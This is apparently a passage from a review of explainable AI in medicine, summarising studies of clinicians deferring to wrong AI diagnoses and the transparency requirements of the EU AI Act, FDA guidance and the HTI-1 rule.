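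High agreement with wrong predictions isn't all due to the AI, because the cases a model gets wrong can be difficult for doctors too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which some physicians could see the program's suggestions and others could not. When physicians could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, physicians still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. A survey that reports how many doctors agreed with a false diagnosis, but has no comparison group, may therefore overstate the AI's influence.

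An explanation can also help doctors question a model's uncertain errors without helping them question its confident ones, where they need help most. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model that reported how uncertain it was. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that the model had marked as uncertain. The researchers report no such improvement for wrong predictions made with high certainty.

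The evidence for a benefit is stronger when the model is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, includes a more favourable study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. This combined score can rise just because clinicians accept more correct advice, so it is weaker evidence that they caught the errors.

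The type of explanation probably matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations about the individual image than with comparisons to typical examples. It also reports that users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think first. Adding such a pause requires no account of the model's internals.

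It is less clear whether experience protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists received suggestions they believed came from an AI. The experiment did not test explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites an experiment on skin diseases in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people when both received explanations. But among the ten clinicians in the study of hospital admission, those with more years of experience followed the AI more often. Doctors may also fail to learn from patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians kept to a wrong AI classification of patients even though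 the patients' recoveries contradicted it.

These studies tested heat maps, written reports and other explanations of individual predictions. None reports testing a description of a model's layers, features or pathways. In the closest work, by Yeo and colleagues, four doctors rated the names of dictionary entries and compared written explanations, but didn't have to decide whether to trust a prediction. CAST's audit trail hasn't had such a test either, and Mu and Chen say it needs one.

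We can only guess how well such descriptions would work. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the statement "this prediction depends mostly on a feature for old age" would have spared doctors from having to interpret bright patches on the bones. But a clear medical phrase may sound more convincing than a heat map, and it would do more harm if the label were wrong.

### What the rules ask for

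The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data it needs. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical means of explaining its output. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and the European Commission has proposed changes to how the Act treats such devices.

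Annex IV of the Act, which lists the technical documentation developers must prepare, comes closest to requiring information about a model's internals. The documentation must cover the system's "general logic", the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. A developer could probably meet this requirement by describing the architecture, the training task and the data. For CLMBR-T-Base, this would include its 12 layers and its training to predict the next event, but not what layer 6 has learned to represent. Article 86 gives some people affected by an AI-assisted decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

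In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that analyses medical images or signals, such as electrocardiograms, as a medical device. Software that gives clinicians recommendations based on other medical information can be exempt under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, it must let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance on this exemption recommends a plain-language summary of the algorithm's logic or methods, the data behind it and the validation results. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation.

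For AI that counts as a medical device, an FDA draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers describe the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, training data and performance in relevant patient groups. These descriptions cover the network's design but not the functions it acquired in training.

A third set of American rules applies to certified health-record software. In a 2024 rule, HTI-1, the Department of Health and Human Services required this software to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive tool its developer supplies. The items include the tool's purpose, inputs, training data, external validation, performance measures and plans for updates. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements.

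None of these rules requires a developer to identify what a model's learned layers, features or pathways do. They mainly require information about purpose, data, performance and limits, which fits the view that thorough validation is enough, although the Cures Act exemption and Article 13 also call for output that clinicians or hospitals can interpret. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians shown accurate heat maps still followed a biased model, which is a warning against relying on clinicians' interpretation as a safeguard. Article 14 of the AI Act at least requires developers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

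A developer could still submit a functional description voluntarily, for example to support a claim that a mortality model does not depend on the layout of its notes. The most relevant evidence a regulator would need beyond a list of labels would be the effect of switching off the layout features, compared with switching off random ones, and the model's accuracy on notes from a hospital with a different layout. If the model stayed accurate at enough such hospitals, the regulator might not need the description to approve it.
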